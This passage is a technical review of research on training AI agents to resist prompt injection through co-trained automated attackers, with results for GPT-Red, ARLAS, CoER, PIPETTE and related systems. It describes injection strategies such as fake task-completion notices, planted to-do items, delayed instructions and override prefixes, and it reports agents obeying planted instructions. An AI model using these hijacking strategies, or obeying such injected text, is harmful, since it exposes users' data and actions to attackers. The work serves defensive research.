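GPT-Red's large advantage over people on GPT-5.1 also seems to have disappeared. A single attempt from the benchmark in Anthropic's card succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% for an attempt by GPT-Red, which could practise on Sol and revise its text. We would expect this if GPT-5.6 had learned more about GPT-Red than about injections in general. The comparison is loose, however, because the scenarios differ, GPT-Red's average includes rough drafts, and the benchmark consists of selected attacks and leaves out people's failed attempts.

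The poor outside results have other possible explanations. OpenAI's version of the benchmark covers tool use, coding and agents that operate a computer. GPT-Red had trained less on attacks that use images, and OpenAI had left agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's training on GPT-Red's attacks. If most of the successful attacks were in those two areas, the cause would be unfamiliar settings more than unfamiliar attackers, and wider training could fix the problem fairly easily. A breakdown of the results by type of agent for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would help separate these explanations.

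Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison it published, and testers' settings can affect a rival's score. But OpenAI later reported an even higher figure for Sol, 27.0% compared with Anthropic's 20.0%, so the weakness doesn't look like an artefact of Anthropic's testing. The difference between these figures does mean that rates aren't comparable across the two cards. Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 come from different versions of the test.

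Both outside results probably understate what a determined attacker could do to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's version replays attacks from contests held months before the model came out. Some still got through, although they are two or three levels weaker than attacks from a fresh attacker or informed experts working on GPT-5.6 itself.

### What changed with Astra

Astra is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's approach can improve resistance to attackers from outside training. On attacks that Gray Swan had collected from contestants, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about 3. Against GPT-Red, the training attacker, the success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. The two factors aren't strictly comparable because the measures count attempts differently, but the improvement again looked larger against the training attacker.

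It is hard to say how much of the outside gain came from GPT-Red. Astra is a more capable model, and OpenAI also mentions new robustness training techniques without attributing the improvement to any one of them. The Gray Swan figure is for a version with safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the difference from Sol. OpenAI can also receive attacks on its own models from the Arena, so it may have learned something about how contestants work. Comparing Astra with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks would show how much they contributed, but training a model just for that comparison would be very expensive.

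GPT-Red is now of little use as a test of direct injection, because Astra resisted 99.99% of its attacks in that category. A score this high could mean that the defender is very robust or that its attacker can no longer find new attacks, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. OpenAI's answer is to train stronger attackers against each new model. Wallace and colleagues expect a self-reinforcing cycle in which defenders and attackers keep improving each other. That is plausible while new attackers keep finding weaknesses, but each model can't be tested properly until the next attacker exists.

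### Jailbreaks and attackers kept out of training

GPT-Red was trained mainly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks, especially multi-turn ones, so GPT-5.6's jailbreak results roughly indicate how far the hardening extends to a related kind of attack. OpenAI turned off the model's outer safeguards and tested it against attackers that could probe it, adapt and escalate during a conversation. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

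The additional training against injections produced no visible gain against jailbreaks. In the 2024 experiments, training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a ranking of instructions did make it more robust to jailbreaks, but it was much less robust to begin with. OpenAI calls the new results directional and warns that they vary more when attackers have many attempts, partly because a single grading error is then enough to record a failure.

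According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the system card, four private red-team organisations outside OpenAI also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, using both human experts and automated methods, and OpenAI dealt with their findings before launch. This kind of testing belongs near the top of the ladder. But a list of fixed weaknesses doesn't give a success rate or show whether training on GPT-Red's attacks made the model harder for the testers to break.

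For Astra, OpenAI addressed the main weakness of the GPT-Red results by taking half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker whose output it had not used in training. Astra refused a high proportion of the prompts in these tests. Earlier models did worse, partly because the attackers had written the prompts to break those models.

A second test used attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI had kept them out of training and describes them as quite different from the attackers it trained on. Astra succeeded only if it withstood every attempt in a given budget. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, which is better evidence of generalisation than any score against GPT-Red. However, OpenAI chose and ran the attackers itself. They were attempting jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show how Astra would do against an equally unfamiliar attacker that plants instructions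 in its email.

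## ARLAS and CoER: tool-using agents co-trained with injection attackers

ARLAS and CoER, two research systems, train the final agent alongside its attacker, whereas GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker that had trained against other models. Both systems also bring back earlier opponents during training, so that the agent keeps practising against old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. CoER's headline attack success rate is 0.2%, measured with an attacker from its own training run. An outside attacker succeeded 14% of the time.

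### ARLAS and its past attackers

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to carry out tasks on web pages in BrowserGym, a simulated browser. Each agent holds invented private details about its user, such as a password. At every step, an attacker adds an injection to the page, and the agent then chooses an action, such as filling in a field. If the agent enters any of the private details, the attacker gets +1, the agent gets −1, and the episode ends. If the agent finishes the task without entering any, it gets +1 and the attacker gets −1. If the agent fails the task or runs out of steps, both get −1.

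The team calls this a zero-sum game, although both sides lose when the task fails. A more practical problem is that the agent is penalized no more for leaking a password than for failing the task, so an agent that is going to fail anyway has no incentive to protect the data.

The agent and the attacker first imitate successful episodes from larger models, and reinforcement learning then updates them together. The attacker always trains against the latest agent. The agent trains against an attacker drawn at random from all versions saved so far. If it faced only the latest attacker, it could forget how to resist an older attack, which the attacker could then use again.

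The table gives attack success rates against agents built on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The middle column shows how often the final ARLAS attacker succeeded on new BrowserGym tasks. The last column gives rates on AgentDojo, whose tasks and attacks the agents had not trained on.

| Training | Final ARLAS attacker | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 6.3% |
| Tasks only, no attacks | 48% | 8.0% |
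| SPAG, an older co-training method | 45% | 5.4% |
| Co-training with the latest attacker only | 41% | 6.6% |
| Attacks from a frozen model that revises them | 39% | 6.5% |
| ARLAS, with all past attackers | 34% | 5.4% |

Including past attackers in training lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 34%, but this comparison favours ARLAS because only its agent had trained against versions of the test attacker. Without past attackers, co-training did no better than training on attacks from a frozen model.

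On AgentDojo, the fairer test, ARLAS lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population of attackers is critical for generalisation, because the agent co-trained with only the latest attacker didn't improve. But SPAG also uses only the latest attacker, and it did as well as ARLAS.

Results for the other model, Qwen3 14B, were worse. The final attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the untrained agent and 17% against the fully trained one, although the trained agent completed more tasks. The team points out that Qwen3 already resisted most attacks before training. This explains why it had less to gain, but not why ten or more rounds of co-training gave it no advantage against the strongest attacker. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 1.6% to 1.4%.

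Wang's team stresses that it had the resources to test only two open models, and it leaves larger models and injections hidden in images to later work.

Their claim that the attacks became more diverse also needs care, because they measured the spread of all attacks written up to a given point, which can grow even if each successive attacker has a narrower range than the one before. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) looked for shared wording instead. Late in training, 83% to 88% of a co-trained attacker's attacks had a common opening, about the same as for an attacker facing a frozen defender. More than half of these attacks still worked, so the attacker had little reason to change them. The defender received only brief updates in that experiment, and longer ones might have forced more variety.

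### The game in CoER

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker respond to the agent during a task. The agent works for a user with tools such as a bank account, a calendar or an online shop. The attacker can write only in marked places in the tools' output, once in each place. When the agent reaches one of these places, the attacker sees the user's task, the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, and then writes an injection. The agent continues the same task, and the attacker may get another chance. The attacker never sees the agent's private reasoning or system prompt, but it knows exactly which tool call it has to cause.

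Programs check separately whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task, since both can happen in one run. The agent's payoff is

$$R_D=\begin{cases}1 & \text{task finished, attack failed}\\ -0.2 & \text{task unfinished, attack failed}\\ -1 & \text{attack succeeded}\end{cases}$$

The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack. After a failed attack, it gets 0.05 if all its injections had the right format and 0 otherwise. It gets no extra reward for stopping the agent from finishing its task, so the reward doesn't encourage it to merely disrupt the agent.

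Unlike those in ARLAS, these payoffs make a hijacking much worse than an unfinished task. They also discourage the agent from giving up too easily. If an agent will either finish safely or be hijacked, giving up has the higher expected payoff only when the agent's chance of finishing safely is below 40%.

### Past opponents on both sides, then teachers

CoER has three stages. The attacker and the agent both start from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Before the game begins, the attacker learns from 3,995 successful attack runs that two larger models produced against the untrained agent.

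The second stage trains both the attacker and the agent with reinforcement learning. It also uses up to four past versions of each, favouring those that earned high rewards across all seven task domains. Of the runs with injections, 40% pit the current attacker against the current agent, 25% use a past attacker, 25% use a past agent, and 10% use fixed attack templates. Past agents, which ARLAS does not use, give the attacker a wider range of behaviour to exploit. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders for the same reason.

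In the third stage, the attackers stop learning and attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the training tasks. The agent then learns to imitate 5,760 demonstrations, which consist of runs in which these teachers resisted the attack and finished the task, plus some runs in which no injection appeared.

The next table shows the main results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three evaluations of each trained model. Each evaluation had 157 tasks without attacks, 168 with fixed attacks and 1,187 with the adaptive attacker. The last column counts runs in which the agent finished the task and the adaptive attack failed.

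| Training | Tasks finished, no attack | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed templates only | 75.6% | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, no past opponents | 80.0% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with past opponents | 79.2% | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then teacher demonstrations | 80.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

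The three middle rows differ little under fixed attacks. These attacks were also a weak test, because Zhang and colleagues had used fixed templates in training and don't claim that the results extend to new templates.

The adaptive attacker did much better than the templates, mostly, it seems, because it wrote attacks that suited the task, and only partly because it could react. In a separate test against the untrained agent, with up to three injections per run, it succeeded 38.8% of the time with full feedback. With no record of the run or its earlier attempts, it succeeded 29.6% of the time, still more than twice the templates' rate.

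### How much past opponents helped

Co-training with past opponents lowered the adaptive rate from 28.1% to 25.8%. The gain is small, and each row of the table comes from one training run, so another pair of runs might show a different gap. Changing the learning algorithm had a larger effect. With fixed templates alone, the rate was 31.0% using PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards, and 39.8% using GRPO.

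Zhang's team also tested each pool of past opponents separately. With no past opponents, the attacker succeeded in 338 of 1,187 cases. Adding past attackers, as in ARLAS, reduced this to 332. Adding past agents instead reduced it to 327, and using both reduced it to 313.

Past opponents had a clearer effect on the attackers. Against the untrained agent, an attacker trained without past opponents succeeded in 57.4% of the runs where it could inject anything. Training it against past agents raised this to 63.1%, and using both pools raised it to 65.7%. The attacker's gains from past agents carried over only slightly to the agent trained against it.

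### What the demonstrations added

The fall from 25.8% to 0.2% came from the third stage. To find out which part of the process caused it, Zhang and colleagues varied the agent's starting point and the attacks the teachers faced, while keeping the teachers, the number of demonstrations and the amount of training the same.

| Agent before the demonstrations | Attacks on the teachers | Success, one attempt | Success, eight attempts |
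|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Untrained | From co-trained attackers | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Co-trained | Fixed | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Co-trained | From co-trained attackers | 0.25% | 5.0% |

An untrained agent that imitated teachers under fixed attacks ended up at 15.0%, compared with 25.8% for co-training alone. On this test, good demonstrations therefore helped more than co-training with a learning attacker. A plausible reason is that a reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which step went wrong, whereas a demonstration shows the right action at every step.

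Co-training still gave the agent a better starting point, and it produced attackers whose attacks made the demonstrations more useful. But the second benefit is hard to separate from familiarity with the test, because the test attacker came from the same training run as the attackers that faced the teachers.

### Where the test attacker came from

According to the appendix to *CoER*, the common test attacker is the attacker selected from co-training, with its weights frozen. It gets the same instructions as in training, including a list of suggested disguises for an injection. The tasks are new combinations from the seven domains used in training. This is the lowest rung of the ladder in the opening section, where the training attacker gets new tasks. The attacker is iterative-adaptive because it revises its text during a run, but it was not retrained for the agent under test.

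The 25.8% in the main table is the rate at which the co-trained agent fell to an attacker from its own training, so co-training left it vulnerable even to the kind of attack it was trained to resist. The agents trained without past opponents and those trained only on templates had never faced this attacker. That puts them at a disadvantage, so the true benefit of past opponents could be smaller than 2.3 points.

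The test attacker also isn't very strong by current standards. It succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4, which had no CoER training, and 0.4% of the time against the teacher GLM-5.2. CoER usefully brought a small model to about the level of its better teacher, but the small model's 0.2% rate is not exceptional against this attacker.

### New attacks on the finished agent

Zhang's team later attacked the final model with four attackers saved from co-training, giving each two attempts at every case. The first attempt broke three cases, and all eight together broke 59, or 5.0%. If each attempt had an independent 0.25% chance of breaking a case, eight would break only about 2% of cases. The other seven attempts broke an average of eight new cases each, so the first attempt, which produced the headline figure, was one of the less successful ones.

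The more demanding test froze the finished agent and trained an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate on the held-out cases started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successes), and then fell. This result counts in CoER's favour, since the test is on the fourth rung and few of the other co-trained models have been tested this way.

This was an easy version of that test, though. The attacker started from a co-trained checkpoint of the same base model and succeeded less than once in 250 runs, which gave it almost no information about what to change. The Go researchers had the same problem with their first adversary and solved it by training it against weak versions of KataGo first. Here, an attacker could train first against the co-trained agent from before the demonstrations, then move to the finished agent as the attacker improved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers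 built on a different base model might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

### Attackers from outside the training run

Two external benchmarks better test how far the robustness extends. InjecAgent replays stored injections, none of which the team used in training. Its enhanced version starts each injection with a fixed instruction to override earlier ones. *AgentLAB* (2026) covers attacks on agents over long tasks, including injections that add a malicious task to the user's own. Here GPT-5.4 writes the attacks and can rewrite each failed attack once.

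| Test | Attacker | Untrained | Co-trained | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main adaptive test | From CoER's training | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent, plain | Stored attacks | 7.5% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | Stored attacks | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| AgentLAB | GPT-5.4 | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

The demonstrations clearly helped against unfamiliar stored attacks but made almost no difference against GPT-5.4. With them, 16 fewer attacks succeeded in 949 cases, which could easily be chance, while the success rate of CoER's own attacker fell by a factor of more than a hundred. The demonstrations also helped the agent with its work, raising the share of AgentLAB tasks it finished safely from 70.4% to 77.1%.

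Both the attacker and the kinds of goal it pursued changed, and the published results don't separate their effects. Unfamiliar tools can't explain the difference, because AgentLAB uses four of the tool environments from the main test. The common attacker succeeded eight times across all three evaluations, so its success rate in those four environments was at most 0.4%.

The 0.2% is therefore good evidence that CoER resists its own family of attackers, but it tells us little about outside attackers. For a capable outside attacker with two tries, 14% is a better estimate, and more tries would probably raise it. Nobody has yet reported testing CoER against human red-teamers or a trained attacker developed separately, such as PISmith.

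Co-training looks more effective in this comparison than in the main table. It cut the success rate of GPT-5.4, an attacker the agent had never trained against, from 37.4% to 15.8%. But the team didn't report an AgentLAB result for the agent trained only on fixed templates, so some of this gain may have been possible without a learning attacker.

The agent's usefulness also changed unevenly across types of task. In a broader test with one fixed template, it completed 80.9% of attack-free tasks both before and after training. But its score fell from 94% to 69% on banking tasks, of which there were only 16, and rose from 35% to 60% on shopping tasks.

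### Two later co-trained agents

An easy way to test such agents is to change how an attack is delivered but keep its goal. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the planted instruction looked like a normal part of the work and took effect several steps later. Success rates rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign and from 15% to 33% against the filter PIGuard. CoDeL trains an agent against a program that searches specifically for delayed attacks. This training lowered the average attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%, but a test with delayed attacks favours CoDeL, just as a test with CoER's attacker favours CoER.

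Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, included an outside attacker in their main results. They co-trained a 4B web agent and an attacker on web pages simulated by a model, and kept attacks from earlier rounds in the training data. They measured how often the agent finished its task rather than how often the attacker reached a particular goal. Task completion rose from 48.1% to 57.5% against the training attackers, and from 23.0% to 30.7% against Kimi-K3, a much larger model that took no part in training.

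The agent improved nearly as much against the outside attacker as against the training attackers, unlike in CoER's final stage. Some of this improvement probably came from the agent becoming more capable, because task completion without any attack also rose, from 74.9% to 81.3%. An earlier training stage with no attacks had already raised completion against the training attackers to about 54%. With Kimi-K3 attacking, the finished agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks, compared with about a fifth when there was no attack.

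## PIPETTE: one model hardened with the attacks of two different attackers

Studies of co-trained agents usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of training attacker matters. PIPETTE (He et al., November 2026) shows the effect of that choice more clearly, by training the same model in the same way on two collections of attacks, one from each of the automated attackers PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith was the more successful attacker, yet the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

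Both attackers practised beforehand on the unhardened model, so this experiment isn't self-play. It is still relevant to self-play, because a defender trained alongside its attacker also learns only from the attacks it receives.

### Two collections of attacks

Both attackers targeted 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents that shop, use GitHub and run daily errands. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and supplied 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and supplied 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that it was strong against other models, with success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

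He et al. then trained Qwen3-4B on each collection by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to act as it would have acted without the injection. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the planted one. They repeated the whole procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, which made four comparisons.

The test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks absent from training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting between turns of a conversation. TAP and the genetic search from Nasr's study rewrite their attacks, with up to 250 attempts per task for TAP and 248 for the genetic search. For each defender, the table shows the success rate of the most successful attack, with the number of tasks in brackets.

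| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

### Nineteen tasks against eleven

Hardening with PISmith's attacks gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons, but the gap was larger than two tasks in only one of them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls this a small test. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons provide little evidence about whether a bigger collection helps.

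For the largest gap, a standard test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives

$$z=\frac{0.475-0.275}{\sqrt{0.375\times 0.625\times\left(\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{40}\right)}}\approx 1.8$$

If the two defenders were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. This suggests a real difference but doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

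Both defenders faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired test would be better than an unpaired one. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) used a paired test, McNemar's test, to compare attacks on AgentDojo. McNemar's test counts only the tasks on which the two defenders' results differ. If the 11 tasks that one defender lost are all among the 19 that the other lost, the exact p-value is about 0.8%. If none of them are, it is about 20%. Only task-by-task results can show which p-value is closer to the truth, and neither kind of test accounts for luck in training.

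The 40 tasks are also unusually easy to attack. He and colleagues chose them because fixed attacks had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B, and they preferred cases where the agent had also finished the user's job. The rates are therefore much higher than they would be on a random sample of tasks. This matters less when comparing the two collections, since every defender faced the same 40 tasks.

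Some of the RL-Hammer defender's advantage might come from giving up on tasks more often, which gives an attacker fewer chances. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before reinforcement learning, 60.8% after training on PISmith's attacks, and 54.6% after training on RL-Hammer's.

Another problem is that TAP broke the undefended Llama model on 7.5% of the tasks and the genetic search broke it on 17.5%, both lower than the 25.0% and 27.5% in the table after reinforcement learning. Either ChatInject was the most successful attack there, or training made Llama slightly easier for the searches to hijack.

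### Why rewards for new wording fail

He et al. think that PISmith broke more tasks by reusing the same few strategies. This would be mode collapse, which also affected GPT-Red's early runs and the attackers in the Microsoft study. A defender trained on thousands of such attacks might then learn to resist only a few strategies.

PISmith's developers had tried to prevent this. When they trained an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B with ordinary GRPO, it fixed on its few early successes and stopped improving. *PISmith* therefore adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next token is. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level. Its weight depends on $\bar r$, the current share of attacks that succeed:

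$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{for }\bar r<\tau$$

Once the success rate reaches the threshold $\tau$, the weight stays at its minimum, $\beta_{\text{base}}$, so the attacker is least encouraged to explore once it has found an attack that works. PISmith also counts rare successes more heavily in training. This helps it break a strong defence, but presumably also makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever succeeded first.

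Entropy has another weakness as a measure of variety, because an attacker can choose its words unpredictably while using the same trick every time. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that shared few phrases with one another, or whose embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) were far apart. They found that attackers tended to game these rewards. According to He and colleagues, the attackers changed capitalization, reworded sentences or added irrelevant text at the start, but kept the same strategy.

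### Measuring strategies with a dictionary

PIPETTE compares how attacks work instead of how they are worded. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes the strategy it uses to redirect the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is finished and that new instructions apply. Another is to present the planted task as an item on an existing to-do list. A single injection can combine several strategies.

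An embedding model turns each description into a vector. Dictionary learning then looks for a small set of basic strategies from which it can rebuild all the descriptions:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\frac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the description vectors, and the columns of $D$ are PIPETTE's 32 basic strategies. $\Gamma$ gives the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second favours descriptions built from only a few strategies, so that reworded versions of one trick share a column of $D$.

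To judge a new injection, the system finds the basic strategies in the dictionary that best rebuild the injection's description and asks a larger model how fully they explain the attack. The answer becomes an Explainability Score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the dictionary already covers the attack, and a score near 0 means the attack does something new.

He's team used this score to check for mode collapse. Every 25 training steps, they built a dictionary from all the attacks an attacker had found so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject's attacks. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, the score should rise. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two dictionaries.

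This supports the explanation, but ChatInject is only one family of attacks, and the score comes from language models whose judgements nobody has checked against human labels. The team also doesn't claim that poor coverage of strategies is the only reason for the gap in robustness.

### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns a reward for success and a smaller one for novelty:

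$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times\left(1-\text{ES}(D,d)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the injection, ES is its Explainability Score, and success is 1 or 0. Multiplying by success prevents the attacker from earning the novelty reward by writing nonsense. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the older strategies in it, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to one of them.

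In self-play, the improving defender pushes the attacker to try new strategies. Here the defender stays frozen, and the novelty reward provides that push by nearly disappearing once an attack's strategy enters the dictionary. The attacker still earns the ordinary reward for repeating an attack that works, so the pressure to change strategy is weaker than in successful co-training. This approach also takes less compute because the defender isn't retrained.

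PIPETTE-Red broke 70.5% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B and supplied 8,299 attacks. Its dictionaries eventually explained ChatInject much better than the others did, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Models trained on its attacks were the most robust in all four settings. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack succeeded on 20.0% of the tasks after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 10.0% and 5.0% for Llama. Across the four settings, these models lost 15 of 160 cases, while models trained on RL-Hammer's attacks lost 33 and those trained on PISmith's lost 43.

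These results are more convincing than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer, but PIPETTE-Red differed from the other attackers in more than its novelty reward. At each step, it made 6 attempts at each of 12 tasks, whereas the others made 16 or 32 attempts at each of 4 tasks. Over 250 steps, each task came up about five times for PIPETTE-Red and about twice for the others. Seeing more tasks could produce more varied attacks even without a novelty reward. PIPETTE-Red also had the largest collection on both models.

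### RETA's test, phase by phase

In June 2026, the same four researchers had tested the novelty reward more directly in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which introduced RETA, PIPETTE's predecessor.

PIPETTE began with a pilot in which Qwen3-4B trained on fixed attacks plus attacks from RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates that AgentDojo already contained. After training, the average success rate of five unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but those five included the same two templates. The success rate of one of the other three rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The model had probably learned to resist attacks that looked like RL-Hammer's, with little benefit against the rest.

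The main test compared RL-Hammer with and without a novelty reward. The team divided each run into five phases of 50 steps and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. They then attacked each defender with ChatInject. They also measured how well a fixed dictionary of previously seen strategies explained the attacks. The table gives the results for the first and last phases.

| Attacker's reward | Explained by known strategies, first phase | Last phase | ChatInject succeeds, first phase | Last phase |
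|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| Success and novelty | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

Without the novelty reward, the attacker drifted towards familiar strategies, and its later attacks were slightly worse training material. With the reward, its attacks became less familiar and trained better defenders. This is the pattern He and colleagues expected.

However, the last defender trained with the novelty reward was only as robust as the first one trained without it. The run with the reward appeared to improve mostly because its first defender was so weak. The first-phase attacks in the two runs were about equally familiar, yet ChatInject succeeded 50% of the time against the first defender trained with the reward and 20% against the first one trained without it. If similar attacks can produce defenders that differ by 30 points, much of the 20-point gap between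 PISmith and RL-Hammer could also be due to chance in training. Repeating both experiments several times would show how much.

### How the finished agents held up

The complete PIPETTE system also trains the defender to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. A judge model rewards the defender for making these checks.

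PIPETTE also rewards individual tokens, in addition to the score at the end of the task. During training, the developers know exactly which text is the injection. They can therefore compare how likely each token would be if the model had been told to ignore the injection and how likely if it had been told to obey:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^-,y_{<j})}$$

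Here $y_j$ is the token, $y_{<j}$ the tokens before it, and $H$ everything the agent has read. $z^+$ is the instruction to ignore the injection, and $z^-$ is the instruction to obey it. Training favours tokens with a positive score.

The next table shows how often each search succeeded on the 40 tasks. The last column gives the share of user tasks the agent finished under the genetic search.

| Model | Defence | TAP, 250 attempts | Genetic search, 248 attempts | User's task finished |
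|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, are the most informative. Before PIPETTE's training, the genetic search broke the model on 37 of the 40 tasks, so the search was clearly capable of finding attacks. After training, it broke the model on 4. The search broke Llama on so few tasks before training that a low rate afterwards is much weaker evidence that the training helped.

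Fixed attacks almost never worked. Their average success rate on AgentDojo was below 0.5% for three of the models and 2.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. Rates on a separate benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ranged from 0.5% to 1.75%. But Meta-SecAlign also kept fixed attacks below 1% on Llama, so these tests are of little use for comparing the two defences.

Without attacks, the trained agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, compared with 61.9% before training, and Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8%, compared with 93.8%. PIPETTE stopped attackers from hijacking GPT-OSS-20B, but attacks still disrupted its ordinary tasks. It completed 49.5% of them without attacks but only 24.2% under fixed attacks, about the same as without PIPETTE.

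The training and test tasks don't overlap, though they are related. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, so the two share tools for email, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar.

The searches are outside attackers that revise their attempts, so they are on the third rung of the ladder in the opening section. Their standard prompts contained no information about PIPETTE, which makes them iterative-adaptive but not defense-adaptive. He and colleagues accept that searches with a larger budget might break more tasks.

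RETA faced a wider range of attackers, including PISmith, RL-Hammer and the AutoInject method from *Learning to Inject*, each trained against the finished defender. None of the three succeeded on more than 5% of the tasks, but PISmith and RL-Hammer had only 80 queries per task. In the same test, PISmith broke the Llama version of Meta-SecAlign on 2.5% of the tasks, although PISmith's developers had reported 87% on other benchmarks with a fully trained attacker. The low rates against RETA are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a fully trained PISmith.

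PIPETTE also makes only one pass, from attacker to defender. He et al. suspect that an attacker starting a second round would succeed too rarely to learn much, a problem the fresh attacker in the CoER study also had. They acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model.

### Better attacks or better training

The ablations, which remove parts of the system one at a time, partly separate the effect of varied attacks from that of the new defender training. On Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning left a worst-case rate of 25.0% with RL-Hammer's attacks, 27.5% with PISmith's and 10.0% with PIPETTE-Red's. Switching to PIPETTE's defender training then reduced the genetic search's rate to 2.5%, though that figure doesn't include ChatInject on the same tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the attacks.

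Results for Qwen3-4B were similar. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks with a plain reward cut ChatInject's success rate over 420 tasks from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks before each action lowered it to 2.4%, and adding the token reward lowered it to 1.4%. These additions improved usefulness more, raising the share of user tasks finished under attack from 45.5% to 58.1%. But ChatInject is a fixed attack, and the strongest of the three attacks still succeeded on 8 of the 40 harder tasks against the model trained with the plain reward.

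RETA's pilot suggests that the defender's training matters more when the attacks are repetitive. Adding similar checks to fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks lowered the genetic search's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5%, and the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. Another table in the same paper gives identical fixed-attack results for a differently trained model, so the 4.2% may be a copying mistake. An agent that checks whether an action serves the user can sometimes resist a strategy it did not see in training. RETA also reports cases where the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted but still carried it out.

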